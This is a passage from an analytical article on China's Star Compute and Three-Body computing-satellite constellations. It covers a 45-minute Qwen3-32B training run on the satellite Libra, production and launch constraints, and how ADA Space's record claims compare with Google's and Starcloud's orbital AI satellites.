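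CAICT's assessment seems to have been more cautious than the headlines. According to the ACN Newswire release, CAICT found the technical approach "initially feasible" and expected the tests to provide engineering data for later work.

### Why did the run end after about half an orbit?

The run filled about 48% of a 95-minute orbit. None of the published accounts explains why it ended there.

Heat is one possible explanation. If the radiators can shed only half the heat the computer produces, operators can run it only about half the time. ADA Space says the cooling system can run continuously, but without a long test, that is only weak evidence against this explanation.

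Power could impose the same limit. Suppose the computer draws 10 kilowatts and the solar panels can spare five. The batteries would supply 3.8 kilowatt-hours during the run, and the panels could recharge them with about 4.1 kilowatt-hours over the rest of the orbit. The Earth's shadow alone is unlikely to be the cause, because a dawn-dusk orbit gets enough sunlight for the run even in the eclipse season.

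**Scheduling**, rather than the satellite's limits, may have ended the run. The engineers could have chosen a fixed number of steps, which the program completed, or they may have needed the satellite for another test. An odd figure like 45 minutes and 33 seconds looks more like a completed job than a preset time limit, though a limit on temperature or battery charge could also produce it.

Ground contact could also explain the timing, as engineers may have wanted a station in view when the run started and when it ended. A satellite that passes over China is near Argentina about half an orbit later, and 汪 reports that the Three-Body Computing Constellation project received first-orbit telemetry there. No source connects Libra with a station in Argentina, so this only illustrates how the timing could arise.

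The cause matters less if the satellite can save its work and continue on the next orbit. For Qwen3-32B, a full saved copy without the gradients would be about 459 gigabytes. Writing it to storage at five gigabytes per second would take a minute and a half, a small part of a 45-minute run. ADA Space has not reported that Libra resumed a run this way.

### What else are the eight satellites meant to do?

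On launch day ADA Space promised to publish results as testing went on, according to 凤凰网科技. The first batch covers only part of the planned AI work:

| Work | November results for the eight satellites |
|---|---|
| Training a model | Loss fell for 45 minutes and 33 seconds; no figures for speed or quality |
| Running a large language model | Libra passed a check with Qwen3-32B; no response times |
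| Analysing images from the cameras | Nothing |
| Answering users and machines on the ground | Nothing beyond the check with Qwen3-32B |
| Updating a model in orbit and putting it to use | Training only; no report of the updated model at work |

#### Images

Deng lists Earth observation instruments among the new satellites' equipment, which presumably includes the low-light cameras. ADA Space has not said what its models will look for in the images.

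Another Chinese operator, the satellite maker MinoSpace, offers an example of what is possible. It uses AI on board its satellites to find targets, flag anomalies and decide which data to send down first, according to Xinhua's *AI-powered Chinese private satellites set 1.5-hour orbital imaging record* (2026). The record is for the time from reaching orbit to delivering the first images, and Xinhua does not say how much of that speed came from the AI.

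The Three-Body project uses a model to check for cloud while a satellite is taking pictures. Yao Kelu, who leads the project's work on models, told 汪 that if there is too much cloud, the model stops the task and plans another attempt. Previously, operators had to download an image to find out that it was useless. A cloud check is a good first job for a computing satellite because the answer is simple and a mistake usually means only one more attempt.

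Xie Lina, deputy director of CAICT's institute for cloud computing and big data, told reporters that computing satellites could receive data from observation satellites by laser and process it in orbit. She said this could cut the time for disaster warnings from several hours to seconds, Deng and Li report. Her forecast depends on the laser network, for which there are no results yet.

#### Users and machines on the ground

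In the long term, ADA Space plans to serve what it calls "silicon-based agents", meaning robots and AI programs. 温 reports that ADA Space wants enough computing power for hundreds of millions of them by 2035. Dongfang Tiansuan's six inference payloads suit this work, but the company's statement, which 上海科技 carried the day after launch, contains no test results.

Libra alone could run Qwen3-32B for about 2,400 users at once, at 20 tokens per second each, if its memory is fast enough and the program processes their requests together. This estimate assumes that Libra runs at 10% of its nominal speed. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, so it would produce about 49,000 tokens per second in total.

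Libra is above any one user's horizon for about ten minutes at a time, so a continuous service would need many more satellites, or laser links that pass requests on to Libra. ADA Space has shown parts of such a service with its earlier satellites. It installed Qwen3 on them from the ground in 2025, and they took part in a robot control test in April 2026. The check on Libra presumably involved questions and answers too, but ADA Space doesn't say who sent the questions, how many there were or how long the answers took.

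#### Model updates

An operator can update a model in orbit by sending up new weights or by training the model on the satellite. Libra's 45-minute run was a step towards training on the satellite. To complete the process, the satellite would have to use the new weights for a real job and do that job better than before.

Another Chinese project is trying this with a narrower task. 李 (2026) reported for China Science Daily, in *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空*, that the test satellite Chenguang-1 carries a small model for monitoring the satellite's health. Zhongke Tianta, the Xi'an company that developed the model, plans to keep training it in orbit so that it can spot faults early. The report appeared three days after the July launch and gives no results.

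### Is it better to train in orbit or on the ground?

The best argument for training in orbit is that some of the data are already there. Zhao Kuibo, a manager at the satellite company Jiusheng, said that low-orbit satellites typically contact the ground four to eight times a day, for five to ten minutes each time. He also said that more than 90% of satellite images can't be used by customers as soon as they are taken, as 杨 (2025) reported for China Securities Journal in *从“天数地算”到“天数天算” 算力新基建启航太空新时代*. A model that trains on the satellite can learn from images that there isn't time to send to the ground.

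Training in orbit can also adapt a model to one particular spacecraft. A camera's sensor changes as it ages, and every pump and battery wears a little differently. Chenguang-1's health model is a sensible use of this training because the useful data come from the satellite itself and the model is small.

Supporters also argue for computing in orbit in general. Deng and Li cite the state broadcaster CCTV on the shortage of energy and space for data centres on the ground. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance in Beijing, told them that solar power in orbit is abundant and that computing there is safer because less data has to travel. These arguments give little support for training a language model on text in orbit, because the text must first be sent up from Earth.

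Training on the ground is much easier. A 45-minute job on 16 H100s takes about 12 chip-hours, which would cost some $36 at an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour. If a chip fails, a technician can replace it. Engineers can also test the new model thoroughly before they send it to a satellite. Zhu Shengchen, whose company supplies one of the Three-Body project's weather models, says the team first checks a model in simulations on the ground, then installs it on the satellite, which sends only the results back down.

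Uploading a model's weights can be slow, because many satellites receive data far more slowly than they send it. Over an illustrative 10-megabit-per-second link, uploading all of Qwen3-32B would take 14.6 hours of contact, spread over 11 to 44 days at the contact times Zhao gave. An adapter with 134 million weights would take under four minutes over the same link and fit into a single pass. With a one-gigabit-per-second uplink, the full model would take about nine minutes.

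Engineers also don't need every image to train a model on the ground. A sample of 10,000 images at five megabytes each comes to 50 gigabytes, which a satellite can send down in about seven minutes at one gigabit per second. People can then label the images, such as by marking which ones show a fire. A satellite can train a model on some tasks without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, but it can't determine on its own whether a bright spot was a fire or a factory roof.

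Training on the ground has an even greater advantage for a large satellite network, because the operator can train and test one model on Earth and send it to hundreds of satellites. If each satellite trained its own version, the operator would have to check hundreds of slightly different models.

For most jobs, training the model on the ground and running it in orbit makes more sense. Training in orbit makes sense when the update is small and the data either can't be sent down in time or apply to only one satellite. ADA Space's schedule fits this. 温 reports that the company expects more than 95% of its first thousand or so satellites to be for inference, and that its goal before 2030 for very large training satellites is to test them in orbit.

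## Which earlier satellites do they join, and how far is the network from its planned size?

The eight satellites join the 12 of Group 01, which ADA Space launched in May 2025. This brings the network to 20 satellites, 0.7% of the planned 2,800. ADA Space wants about 1,000 in orbit before 2030, which would take more than 300 new satellites a year, but it reportedly plans to raise production to 60 a year in 2028.

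### The test satellites of 2024

On 24 September 2024, a Jielong-3 rocket launched eight satellites from the sea near Haiyang, in Shandong province. An ADA Space subsidiary and the laser terminal maker Haixing Guanglian had jointly developed two of them, Xingshidai-21 and 22. Xingshidai-21 carried the Zhijia X2, a palm-sized computer from Zhejiang Lab that weighs less than a kilogram and performs 32 trillion operations per second, according to Qianjiang Evening News's *一箭八星，两颗有浙江血统* (2024).

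The X2's predecessor, the X1, flew in February 2024 and went through more than 100 tests in half a year. The X2 uses half as much power and is at least 30% smaller and lighter. Li Chao of Zhejiang Lab told the newspaper that one satellite image can take up four to five gigabytes, and that the X2 can compress it tenfold without harming its quality. At one gigabit per second, this compression would cut the time to send a five-gigabyte image from 40 seconds to four.

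Libra's nominal 32 PFLOPS is a thousand times the X2's speed, mostly because Libra is a far larger machine. The X2 was a small add-on for processing one satellite's own images, while Libra probably needs a cooling system that can remove around 10 kilowatts of heat. The two speeds may also have been measured in different number formats.

ADA Space listed 15 of the 27 satellites it had launched by May 2026 as still in orbit. They were Xingshidai-18 from February 2024, Xingshidai-21 and 22 from September 2024, and the 12 satellites of Group 01. Xingshidai-15, also launched in September 2024, was not on the list and had probably re-entered. The eight satellites launched in October 2026 raised the total to 23, if none of the 15 has come down since.

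### Group 01

Group 01 followed on 14 May 2025. ADA Space built the satellites and Zhejiang Lab developed their core payloads, according to Tianjiang Shuo's *World's First Space Computing Constellation Successfully Launched*.

The group's total of up to 5 POPS averages about 0.4 POPS per satellite, 13 times as much as the Zhijia X2. Twelve of the company's fifth-generation payloads, rated at 0.744 POPS each, would total almost 9 POPS, so at least some of the satellites must carry something slower.

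The group has 100 Gbps laser links and 30 terabytes of storage, slightly less than two of Dongfang Tiansuan's new payloads hold. Two of its satellites carry detectors for X-rays from space.

### Why do two programmes count the same 12 satellites?

ADA Space counts Group 01 as the start of Star Compute, while Zhejiang Lab counts the same satellites as the start of its Three-Body Computing Constellation. The two programmes had a joint launch event at the 2024 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to IT之家's *国星宇航“星算”计划 03 组卫星下线、近期择机发射，目标 2800 颗算力卫星组网* (2026).

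Zhejiang Lab, a non-profit research institute, does not build satellites. It develops computers and AI models, sets a common standard, and brings in companies and universities to supply the rest. ADA Space sells satellites and wants to sell computing services from its own network.

ADA Space's orders suggest how the partners divided Group 01. The company reported that a research institution in Zhejiang had ordered two computing satellites, payload services for ten more, and a set of ground equipment for controlling satellites. It did not name the institution, but the description fits Zhejiang Lab, and the order covers 12 satellites, the same number as in Group 01. ADA Space's satellite list also separates Xingshidai-27 to 36 from the last two, 37 and 38, and says the company had data-sharing agreements with customers for the first ten. Zhejiang Lab therefore probably bought two satellites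 and put its equipment on ten that belonged to other customers.

Star Compute had 20 computing satellites in orbit in early December 2026, and Three-Body had at least 14, including two that partners added in July. Adding these totals gives 34, but some satellites are counted in both, so there are only 22 different satellites.

### What has Group 01 done in orbit?

Zhejiang Lab published its main results in February 2026, after almost nine months of tests. eHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* reports that the satellites were running ten AI models, including two with eight billion weights each, one for images of the Earth and one for astronomy. By late July the number had doubled to 20, according to China Youth Daily's *三体计算星座：让算力乘着卫星上天* (2026).

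| Date | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Survey of 189 square kilometres in north-west China | The model found stadiums and bridges despite heavy snow |
| 12 November 2025 | Routine imaging in north-west China | The model recognized a fire and the extent of its smoke |
| November 2025 | Upload of Qwen3 by ADA Space | The model ran on Group 01 |
| 6 February 2026 | Water monitoring with three satellites | The satellites shared the work and found important bodies of water under ice |
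| By February 2026 | Links between satellites | Six satellites connected |
| By February 2026 | Classification of gamma-ray bursts | 99% accuracy |
| Announced 3 April 2026 | Control of robots on the ground | Passed all 19 CAICT tests |

The water test is the best evidence so far that Chinese computing satellites can work together. One satellite's instrument collected data, the satellites processed it and passed it between them, a model analysed it, and only the result was sent to Earth. The reports don't say how fast the links were or whether they used lasers. Three-Body uses both laser and microwave links, according to China Daily's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). Connecting half of its 12 satellites took nine months, which suggests that Group 02 may need some time too.

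Detecting gamma-ray bursts is a good use for a computer in orbit, because astronomers have to turn other telescopes towards them quickly to see the fading afterglow. The bursts are flashes from distant explosions and last from a fraction of a second to a few minutes. The 99% figure is hard to judge without the number of bursts in the test. If the model got 99 out of 100 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 95% to almost 100%. The test may also have used recorded data, since small detectors see few bursts in nine months.

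ADA Space uploaded Qwen3 to a satellite in orbit and says this was the first such upload of a general-purpose language model. The reports do not give the model's size. The version with eight billion weights takes up eight gigabytes in an eight-bit format. Sending it over a 10-megabit-per-second link would take about 1.8 hours of contact, or eleven ten-minute passes. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion weights, could be sent in one pass.

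In the robot test, a language model in orbit controlled a robot on the ground. A person typed an instruction, the model turned it into commands, and a link to the ground delivered them to the robot through a software gateway called OpenClaw. The robot then sent back a report of what it had done. 凤凰网科技 lists these steps, but not the 19 tests or the delay between instruction and movement. A perfect score shows that the chain worked under test conditions, but not that a satellite is a good place to control a robot from, especially given the short passes.

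### The two satellites of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, a Lijian-1 rocket added two satellites to Three-Body, both from makers other than ADA Space. One, described earlier, carries the MetaX processor. 汪 reports that its developers also included Yunjian Information, Hangzhou City University and the space company Xuntian Qianhe. It carries a Zhejiang Lab model that plans the satellite's tasks, monitors its health and issues its commands. AI helped design its 3D-printed structure.

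The other is a weather satellite, with forecasting models from Fudan University, the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and a Hangzhou company. Wang Zhi, who leads the constellation's technical group, said conventional forecasts come out four times a day, while the satellite could in theory send down a new one on each pass over China. More frequent forecasts are not necessarily better, because one satellite observes only a narrow strip of the atmosphere on each orbit, while forecasting centres combine data from many satellites, balloons and ground stations. No comparison of the satellite's forecasts with conventional ones has appeared.

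Zhejiang Lab's director, Wang Jian, wants about 1,000 satellites by around 2032. He says a satellite would then pass over any place on Earth every three minutes.

Published figures for the constellation's computing target differ by a factor of 100. China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025) gave it as 1,000 POPS in May 2025, while eHangzhou gave it as 100 quintillion operations per second, or 100,000 POPS, in February 2026. The target may have been raised, or the later figure may be a translation error. The usual Chinese expression for one quintillion, 百亿亿, begins with the character for "hundred", and one quintillion operations per second equals the earlier target of 1,000 POPS.

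### The timetable for 2,800 satellites

Star Compute has a more ambitious schedule than Three-Body. 温 reports that ADA Space expects to have about 1,000 satellites in commercial use before 2030 and all 2,800 in orbit before 2035. Jiemian's *China firm outlines plan for space-based computing network for AI agents* describes the completed network as a shared computing platform orbiting at 500 to 1,000 kilometres.

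ADA Space has been much more careful with investors. In May 2026 it told them it planned to launch the first 100 satellites by 2028, subject to further government approvals. It described 2,800 satellites as the upper limit of the network's radio frequencies and orbits, and said the network could grow without a "fixed deployment scale". The company could therefore fall far short of its target of 1,000 satellites and still meet the plan it gave investors.

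The first 100 satellites look achievable. Twenty are in orbit and the five of Group 03 are waiting for a rocket, so ADA Space has to build another 75 by the end of 2028.

### What do the computing targets imply?

The finished network is supposed to have inference power on the order of 100,000 P and training power on the order of a million P. The company does not give a number format. If it has FP8 in mind, the targets can be compared with Libra and the H100:

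| | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Planned satellites | 2,400 | 400 |
| Total computing power | About 100,000 P | About 1,000,000 P |
| Average per satellite | 42 P | 2,500 P |
| Compared with Libra | 1.3 times | 78 times |
| Equivalent in H100s | 21 | About 1,260 |

To meet the target, an inference satellite would have to be slightly more powerful than Libra. That seems realistic for the 2030s, though it is nearly eight times the average for Group 02. If all 2,400 carried one of Dongfang Tiansuan's current 2-PFLOPS payloads, they would total 4,800 PFLOPS, about 5% of the target.

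In May, ADA Space planned to spend part of the money from its listing on nine test satellites, the two strongest with about 128 POPS each. Each training satellite would need almost 20 times that computing power. If it used H100s, the chips alone would draw about 880 kilowatts, which by the formulas given earlier would require about 2,200 square metres of solar cells and 1,100 square metres of radiator panels.

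Better chips would shrink these areas. If computing power per watt doubles every two years, a satellite with Libra's electrical power could reach about 512 P by 2034, and one with 2,500 P would need about five times Libra's power. If Libra draws 10 kilowatts, that is roughly 50 kilowatts, which would require about 120 square metres of solar cells and 60 of radiators. Such a satellite would be large and expensive, but existing cooling methods have handled several tens of kilowatts. The target depends on eight years of steady progress in chips that ADA Space can buy.

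The 400 training satellites account for over 90% of the promised computing power, and the company intends only to test such satellites in orbit before 2030. About 950 inference satellites at 42 P each would give the network around 40,000 P by 2030, compared with nearly 50 P today.

### Can the factories build enough satellites?

ADA Space plans to produce 16 satellites in the rest of 2026, 36 in 2027 and 60 in 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *国星宇航闯关港交所：80后博士要当“太空包工头”* (2026), an article on the November share offering. The May application did not give these yearly figures, but they fit its goal of 100 satellites by 2028. The 16 may include the eight from October and the five of Group 03, because building 16 more in the last seven weeks of the year would be much faster than the company's usual pace.

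Even if the 16 are all additional, and every satellite built by the end of 2028 joins Star Compute and reaches orbit immediately, the network would have 132 satellites. ADA Space would then need 868 more in 2029, over 14 times its planned output for 2028. Spread evenly from 2027 to 2029, the missing 980 satellites come to about 327 a year.

New factories will help, but not enough. The Chongzhou plant can print about 200 sets of structural parts a year, some of them for other companies. A much larger centre in Shenzhen, costing about 543 million yuan, is due to start work in 2027, though the company plans to keep spending on the building into 2028.

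Permits could also limit the network's growth. The state planning agency has approved 60 satellites, including the 12 of Group 01. If that approval also covers the eight October satellites and the five of Group 03, 35 remain, about one year's production at the 2027 rate. ADA Space's clearance for frequencies and orbits is larger, covering 3,156 satellites.

### How many rockets would that take?

Putting 980 satellites in orbit in three years would take 123 launches at eight satellites per rocket, as in October, or 49 launches at 20 per rocket.

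China carried out 92 orbital launches in 2025 and put 377 spacecraft into orbit, according to 凤凰网科技. Star Compute alone would need to launch almost as many satellites a year as the whole country did in 2025. It also has to compete for rockets with the GW and Qianfan internet constellations, with planned sizes of about 13,000 and more than 15,000 satellites. Together, those two had 244 satellites in orbit by December 2025. Liu Jian, a vice-president of LandSpace, has calculated that China's plans would take 3,000 launches over ten years, at 20 satellites per launch. This averages 300 launches a year, more than three times the 2025 total.

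Other rocket companies are expanding too. 宋's *太空算力成卫星重点布局领域，中科宇航打造灵活完备空间运输能力* (2026) reports that CAS Space can build 30 Lijian-1 rockets a year, but its launch schedule already extends into the second half of 2027. The rocket had carried 119 satellites on 16 launches, or about seven per launch. At that rate, a year's production would carry only about 220.

ADA Space is designing satellites for different kinds of launch. China in Space describes one type that stacks flat, so that a single rocket can carry many, and a smaller type that can use spare room on other missions. The company also expects launch prices to fall sharply. In a forecast it commissioned, the average price in China drops from about 35,000 yuan per kilogram in 2026 to 10,000 in 2030. Launching a 300-kilogram satellite would then cost about 3 million yuan, down from 10.5 million. The forecast assumes larger and reusable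 rockets, but Chinese companies have only begun to recover rockets after launch.

### Satellites that wear out in three to five years

The satellites' short design life makes the long-term plan harder, because they must be replaced regularly to keep the network at full size. If each satellite lasts five years, a network of 1,000 needs 200 replacements a year, and a network of 2,800 needs 560. If each lasts only three years, the larger network needs more than 930 a year.

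Most satellites launched before 2030 would reach the end of their design life by the end of 2034, when the full network is supposed to be ready. ADA Space would therefore have to launch nearly all 2,800 satellites in the preceding five years, instead of adding 1,800 to an existing 1,000. Some satellites will outlast their design life, but after five years their processors will be far behind newer ones.

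Old satellites also have to leave orbit. At 500 kilometres, the thin upper air usually brings a satellite down within years or a couple of decades. At 1,000 kilometres, this takes centuries or longer, so a satellite needs fuel and a working engine to descend at the end of its life. ADA Space says its satellites have procedures for leaving orbit, but it has not explained how they would work at the top of the planned range.

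### Who will pay for it?

ADA Space's order book shows an average price of about 30 million yuan per satellite. At that price, another 980 satellites would cost 29 billion yuan, or 42 times the company's 2025 revenue. Mass production should lower the price, but even at half the cost, ADA Space could not pay for the network on its own.

ADA Space doesn't intend to pay for the whole network itself, since customers buy many of the satellites. 凤凰网科技 reports that Tencent Cloud and the AI company SenseTime signed agreements with ADA Space in June and July 2026, and that SenseTime ordered two satellites. All 114 satellites on order are computing satellites, and ADA Space could deliver them by the end of 2028 at the earliest. But 77 of the orders were less than six months old in November, and customers have been slow to pay in the past.

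The same article gives reasons to doubt the market. It divides space computing into three businesses: processing a satellite's own images, which already earns money; lending computing power to other satellites, which has only just started; and running data centres in space, which is still far off. No one knows how many satellite owners need to borrow computing power, or whether they would keep paying for it. Repairs are another open question, because an operator can't send a technician and has to launch a replacement.

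The article also describes a conflict among the investors. Local governments want factories in their cities, earlier investors want to sell their shares, and the company wants money to expand. These aims coincided at the listing but may not remain aligned over the eight years it would take to build the full network.

Zhejiang Lab's Li Chao is more optimistic about demand. He expects more than 3,000 Earth-imaging satellites in orbit by 2032, each producing about 0.1 petabytes of data a day. He told China Daily that processing it all would take roughly 100,000 servers. His figures do add up to about 300 petabytes a day, but that is how much the cameras could produce. At one gigabit per second, a satellite would need more than nine days of nonstop transmission to send down one day's data, so today's operators have little reason to take that many pictures, though cheap processing in orbit could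 change that.

Judging by Li's figure, the planned constellations are also very small for the task. Three-Body's original target of 1,000 POPS equals about 500 H100s, which fit into 63 servers. Unless Li means much weaker servers, the constellation could process only a tiny part of the data.

Wang Jian is in no hurry to decide what the satellites are for. He told reporters in July that nobody could have imagined washing machines and refrigerators when electricity was new, and that infrastructure is valuable because other people can invent uses for it. That is reasonable for a non-profit laboratory with a 2032 target. But ADA Space has shareholders and wants to start selling computing services in 2028, so it needs paying users much sooner.

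### Would a smaller network be useful?

A computing network could reach the whole world with far fewer than 2,800 satellites. A satellite at 1,000 kilometres is at least ten degrees above the horizon for about 3.5% of the Earth's surface at any moment, so 100 of them, spread evenly, would put an average of 3.5 within reach of every user. At 500 kilometres the average would be only 1.5, leaving gaps. The present 20 satellites fly in two groups, so most places have none in view most of the time.

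The first 100 satellites could provide nearly continuous service if ADA Space puts them into suitable orbits and the laser links work. But if the company puts most of them into dawn-dusk orbits for the steady sunlight, they will pass over places away from the poles mainly in the morning and evening, and users there will depend on laser links for the rest of the day. Satellites beyond the first 100 would mainly add computing power, and the company could launch them as it gains customers.

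## How do they compare with other AI computers in orbit?

In the November press release carried by ACN Newswire, ADA Space claims three world records: the most powerful single computing satellite, the largest computing network in orbit and the longest continuous training run within one orbit. Published figures support the first two, but only if computing power is measured by adding up nominal speeds. The third is unproven. ADA Space compared Libra with a Google satellite on which no training has been reported, and left out an American satellite that trained a model in 2025.

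### Google's prototype and the 15-minute limit

Project Suncatcher is Google's research programme for AI computing in space. Its prototype satellite launched on 1 October 2026 on a shared SpaceX flight (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). Google built the satellite with Planet, an American satellite imaging company. It is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs for its data centres. Like Group 02, it flies in an orbit with almost constant sunlight.

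After about three weeks of checks, engineers asked the Suncatcher satellite for a haiku, and Gemma 4, one of Google's open-weight language models, wrote one on board. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) calls this the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit. *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the team then tried limericks and questions about the satellite's own systems. Google published the haiku, whereas the coverage of Libra's tests includes no text written by Qwen3-32B.

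The 15-minute limit that ADA Space cites was a forecast from launch day, but the company's release presents it as the longest run the prototype had achieved. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reported that day that the chips would run for 15 minutes at a time because of constraints on managing heat. 快科技's *4枚TPU芯片上天！谷歌太空AI首秀* (2026) gave the same limit and reason on 13 October. Neither article quotes Google for the number, but it probably came from the company, since NPR interviewed Travis Beals, who leads the project, and drew on a Google fact sheet.

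By the end of October, reporters were giving a different time limit, about 20 minutes. Stanciuc, citing TechCrunch, gives this limit for one running TPU and links it to the satellite's power supply of at most one kilowatt. 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026) attributes it to heat instead. Udinmwen's *Google's strangest data center experiment is finally leaving Earth* (2026) had named heat before launch as possibly Google's biggest obstacle. Both explanations could be right, since a power shortage would explain why only one of the four chips can run and heat would explain why it has to stop. A Google DeepMind employee wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy, so the battery may also play a part.

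ADA Space therefore used an outdated number in its 26 November release, though the correction makes little difference. Libra's 45 minutes and 33 seconds is three times the old figure of 15 minutes and still more than twice the corrected figure of 20.

The bigger problem is that ADA Space compared Libra's figure for a training run with a time limit for Google's satellite, which is so far reported only to have answered prompts. Google has a reason to start with prompts, because its radiation tests on the ground suggested that bit flips do less harm when a chip runs a model than when it trains one.

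### Starcloud trained a model first

Starcloud, an American start-up backed by Nvidia, sent a satellite with one H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. According to 新智元, the satellite was running Gemma about a month later, and in December it trained nanoGPT on the works of Shakespeare. NPR says the satellite ran a version of Gemini, Google's main commercial model family, but Gemma is more likely because anyone can download its weights.

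NanoGPT is a short open-source program for training small language models. Its standard Shakespeare exercise trains a model with about 10 million weights in around three minutes on an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor. Starcloud may have chosen a larger model, but the program's best-known larger setting has 124 million weights, about 1/265 as many as Qwen3-32B. ADA Space's more modest claim, that Qwen3-32B is among the largest models trained in orbit, therefore seems correct.

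Starcloud's satellite is the obvious rival for the duration record, since it trained a model ten months before Libra launched. The ADA Space release does not mention it. Neither NPR nor 新智元 mentions a second Starcloud satellite in their October 2026 reports.

### What American companies plan to launch

SpaceX launched Google's prototype and also wants computing satellites of its own. NPR cites a filing with the American securities regulator in which SpaceX expects to start deploying them "as early as 2028". 快科技 reports that SpaceX plans to deploy a satellite called Starmind AI1, with Nvidia chips, in 2027. The 2027 date may be for a trial, or one of the dates may be outdated. Neither article describes a SpaceX AI satellite already in orbit.

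Cowboy Space, a smaller American company, has given a firmer date. Its chief operating officer, Joe Yaffe, said it would run a cluster of Nvidia GB200 chips in orbit in April 2027, according to China Daily's *AI heads to space as orbital computing gathers momentum* (2026). The cluster is meant to process weather data under a research agreement with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and do a paid job for an unnamed AI lab. Yaffe said the company had already cut one weather-data task from 12 hours to 35 seconds in a simulated space environment on the ground.

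That mission could break Libra's record for computing power. A GB200 module combines two AI processors with a conventional one and peaks at about 10 PFLOPS at FP8, without the sparsity technique described earlier. Four modules would exceed Libra's 32 PFLOPS and draw up to about 11 kilowatts. Cowboy Space has not said how many modules it will fly.

### S·AIDC-1 and other Chinese satellites

CAS Space, a company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, launched the Chinese satellite S·AIDC-1 on 20 September 2026, three and a half weeks before Group 02. The Lijian-1 rocket also carried eight other satellites. A computing company also called S·AIDC, not CAS Space, developed the satellite, according to Yicai Global's *China’s CAS Space Sends AI Computing Power Satellite Into Space* (2026).

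S·AIDC-1 carries a camera and an AI computer that picks out targets in the images. CAS Space says this cuts response time from hours to minutes and lists city management, farming and disaster relief among the uses. The announcement doesn't specify the computer's chip, speed or power, and it includes no results.

PEGA-SUS1, an experimental satellite launched on the same day, has a similar purpose. China Daily gives the example of detecting a fire and estimating the burning area. PEGA-SUS1 may have shared the Lijian-1 rocket with S·AIDC-1, but neither report says so.

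Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications leads Tiansuan, a planned network of 300 satellites. The network has no known connection to Dongfang Tiansuan, which supplied six Group 02 payloads. Eight of the 300 satellites had launched by July 2026, according to *China targets new space-based computing network* (Ling, 2026). By October the network was offering regular experimental computing services in orbit.

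### Do the three records hold?

"Undisclosed" in the table means that neither the operators' announcements nor the news reports cited here give the information.

| Operator and satellite | Launch | AI chips | Stated speed and precision | Power | AI work reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA Space, Libra | 14 October 2026 | Undisclosed | 32 PFLOPS at FP8 | Undisclosed | Trained and ran Qwen3-32B; 45-minute training run |
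| Google, Suncatcher prototype | 1 October 2026 | Four TPUs, one in use at a time | Undisclosed | Up to 1 kW | Gemma 4 answered prompts |
| Starcloud, first satellite | November 2025 | One Nvidia H100 | Undisclosed; the chip's rating is just under 2 PFLOPS at FP8 | Undisclosed | Ran Gemma; trained nanoGPT |
| S·AIDC, S·AIDC-1 | 20 September 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No results published |
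| Tiansuan, eight satellites | By July 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Experimental computing service |
| SpaceX, Starmind AI1 | Planned for 2027 or 2028 | Nvidia, type undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |
| Cowboy Space | Planned for April 2027 | Nvidia GB200 cluster | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |

#### The most powerful satellite

Libra has by far the highest published computing power, at 32 PFLOPS. That is 16 times the nominal speed of Starcloud's H100, or eight times if the figure assumes sparsity. Google's prototype has only one kilowatt of power, which would run one H100 with little to spare, so it can't approach Libra's speed.

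Most of the other operators don't give a computing speed, so a more powerful satellite could exist. S·AIDC-1 is unlikely to be one. The Lijian rockets have carried slightly over 21 tonnes in 17 launches, or about 1.2 tonnes per launch. Nine satellites sharing an average load would weigh about 140 kilograms each, which leaves little mass for the solar panels and radiators that a computer like Libra's needs. A military satellite is harder to rule out, because outside observers can see that a spacecraft has large panels but not what they power.

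#### The largest network

Libra's record also gives Star Compute the network record. Libra alone has more computing power than any total another operator has published for satellites in orbit, including the 5 POPS of the 12 satellites that Star Compute shares with the Three-Body Computing Constellation. The rest of Star Compute increases the lead to almost 50 POPS.

The title "the world's largest in-orbit computing constellation" depends on counting only satellites built for AI and similar work. SpaceX has around 10,000 Starlink communications satellites in orbit, and each one contains processors. Together, the satellites would match Star Compute's total if each performed 5 trillion operations per second, which is less than the AI circuits in many recent phones can perform. SpaceX doesn't publish how fast its satellites' processors are, and they mostly handle radio signals and internet traffic.

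#### The longest training run

Libra's record can't be checked until Starcloud's training time is known. Libra trained for many times longer if Starcloud ran only the standard Shakespeare exercise, but it doesn't hold the record if Starcloud trained a bigger model for an hour.

The category is also oddly narrow, because a run "within a single orbit" can last at most about 95 minutes in low orbit. It is unclear how ADA Space would count a run that continued into the next orbit. Engineers care more about whether a satellite can keep training for days, with or without breaks.

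### Why the numbers don't line up

The operators describe their computers in different units. Google used a type of TPU called Trillium in its radiation tests on the ground. If the same type flew in October, each chip has a peak of about 0.9 PFLOPS in a 16-bit format, or 1.8 POPS with eight-bit whole numbers. Neither is an FP8 figure, so both are only roughly comparable with Libra's 32 PFLOPS. The Google satellite has four chips but can power only one of them, so multiplying these figures by four would overstate its computing power.

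None of the operators has published a measured speed. They could do so with fairly little effort by training the same small model on the same text and reporting the time and electricity used. NanoGPT would be suitable, since Starcloud has already run it in orbit. A test of that size would not use all of Libra's processors well, but several satellites could run it.

The length of a single run is also a poor measure of how much work a satellite does over time. If Google's prototype ran for 20 minutes on each of its 15 daily orbits, it would compute for five hours a day and more than 1,800 hours over its planned year of operation. Its total computing time would pass the length of Libra's run on the third orbit. Neither company has published how often its satellite runs computations.

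Adding up the computing power of a network's satellites is only meaningful for some jobs. Twenty unconnected satellites can process 20 batches of images as well as 20 linked ones, but they can't train one model together. ADA Space has published no laser link results for Group 02, so several of the 20 computers counted in its 50 POPS total may still be working alone.

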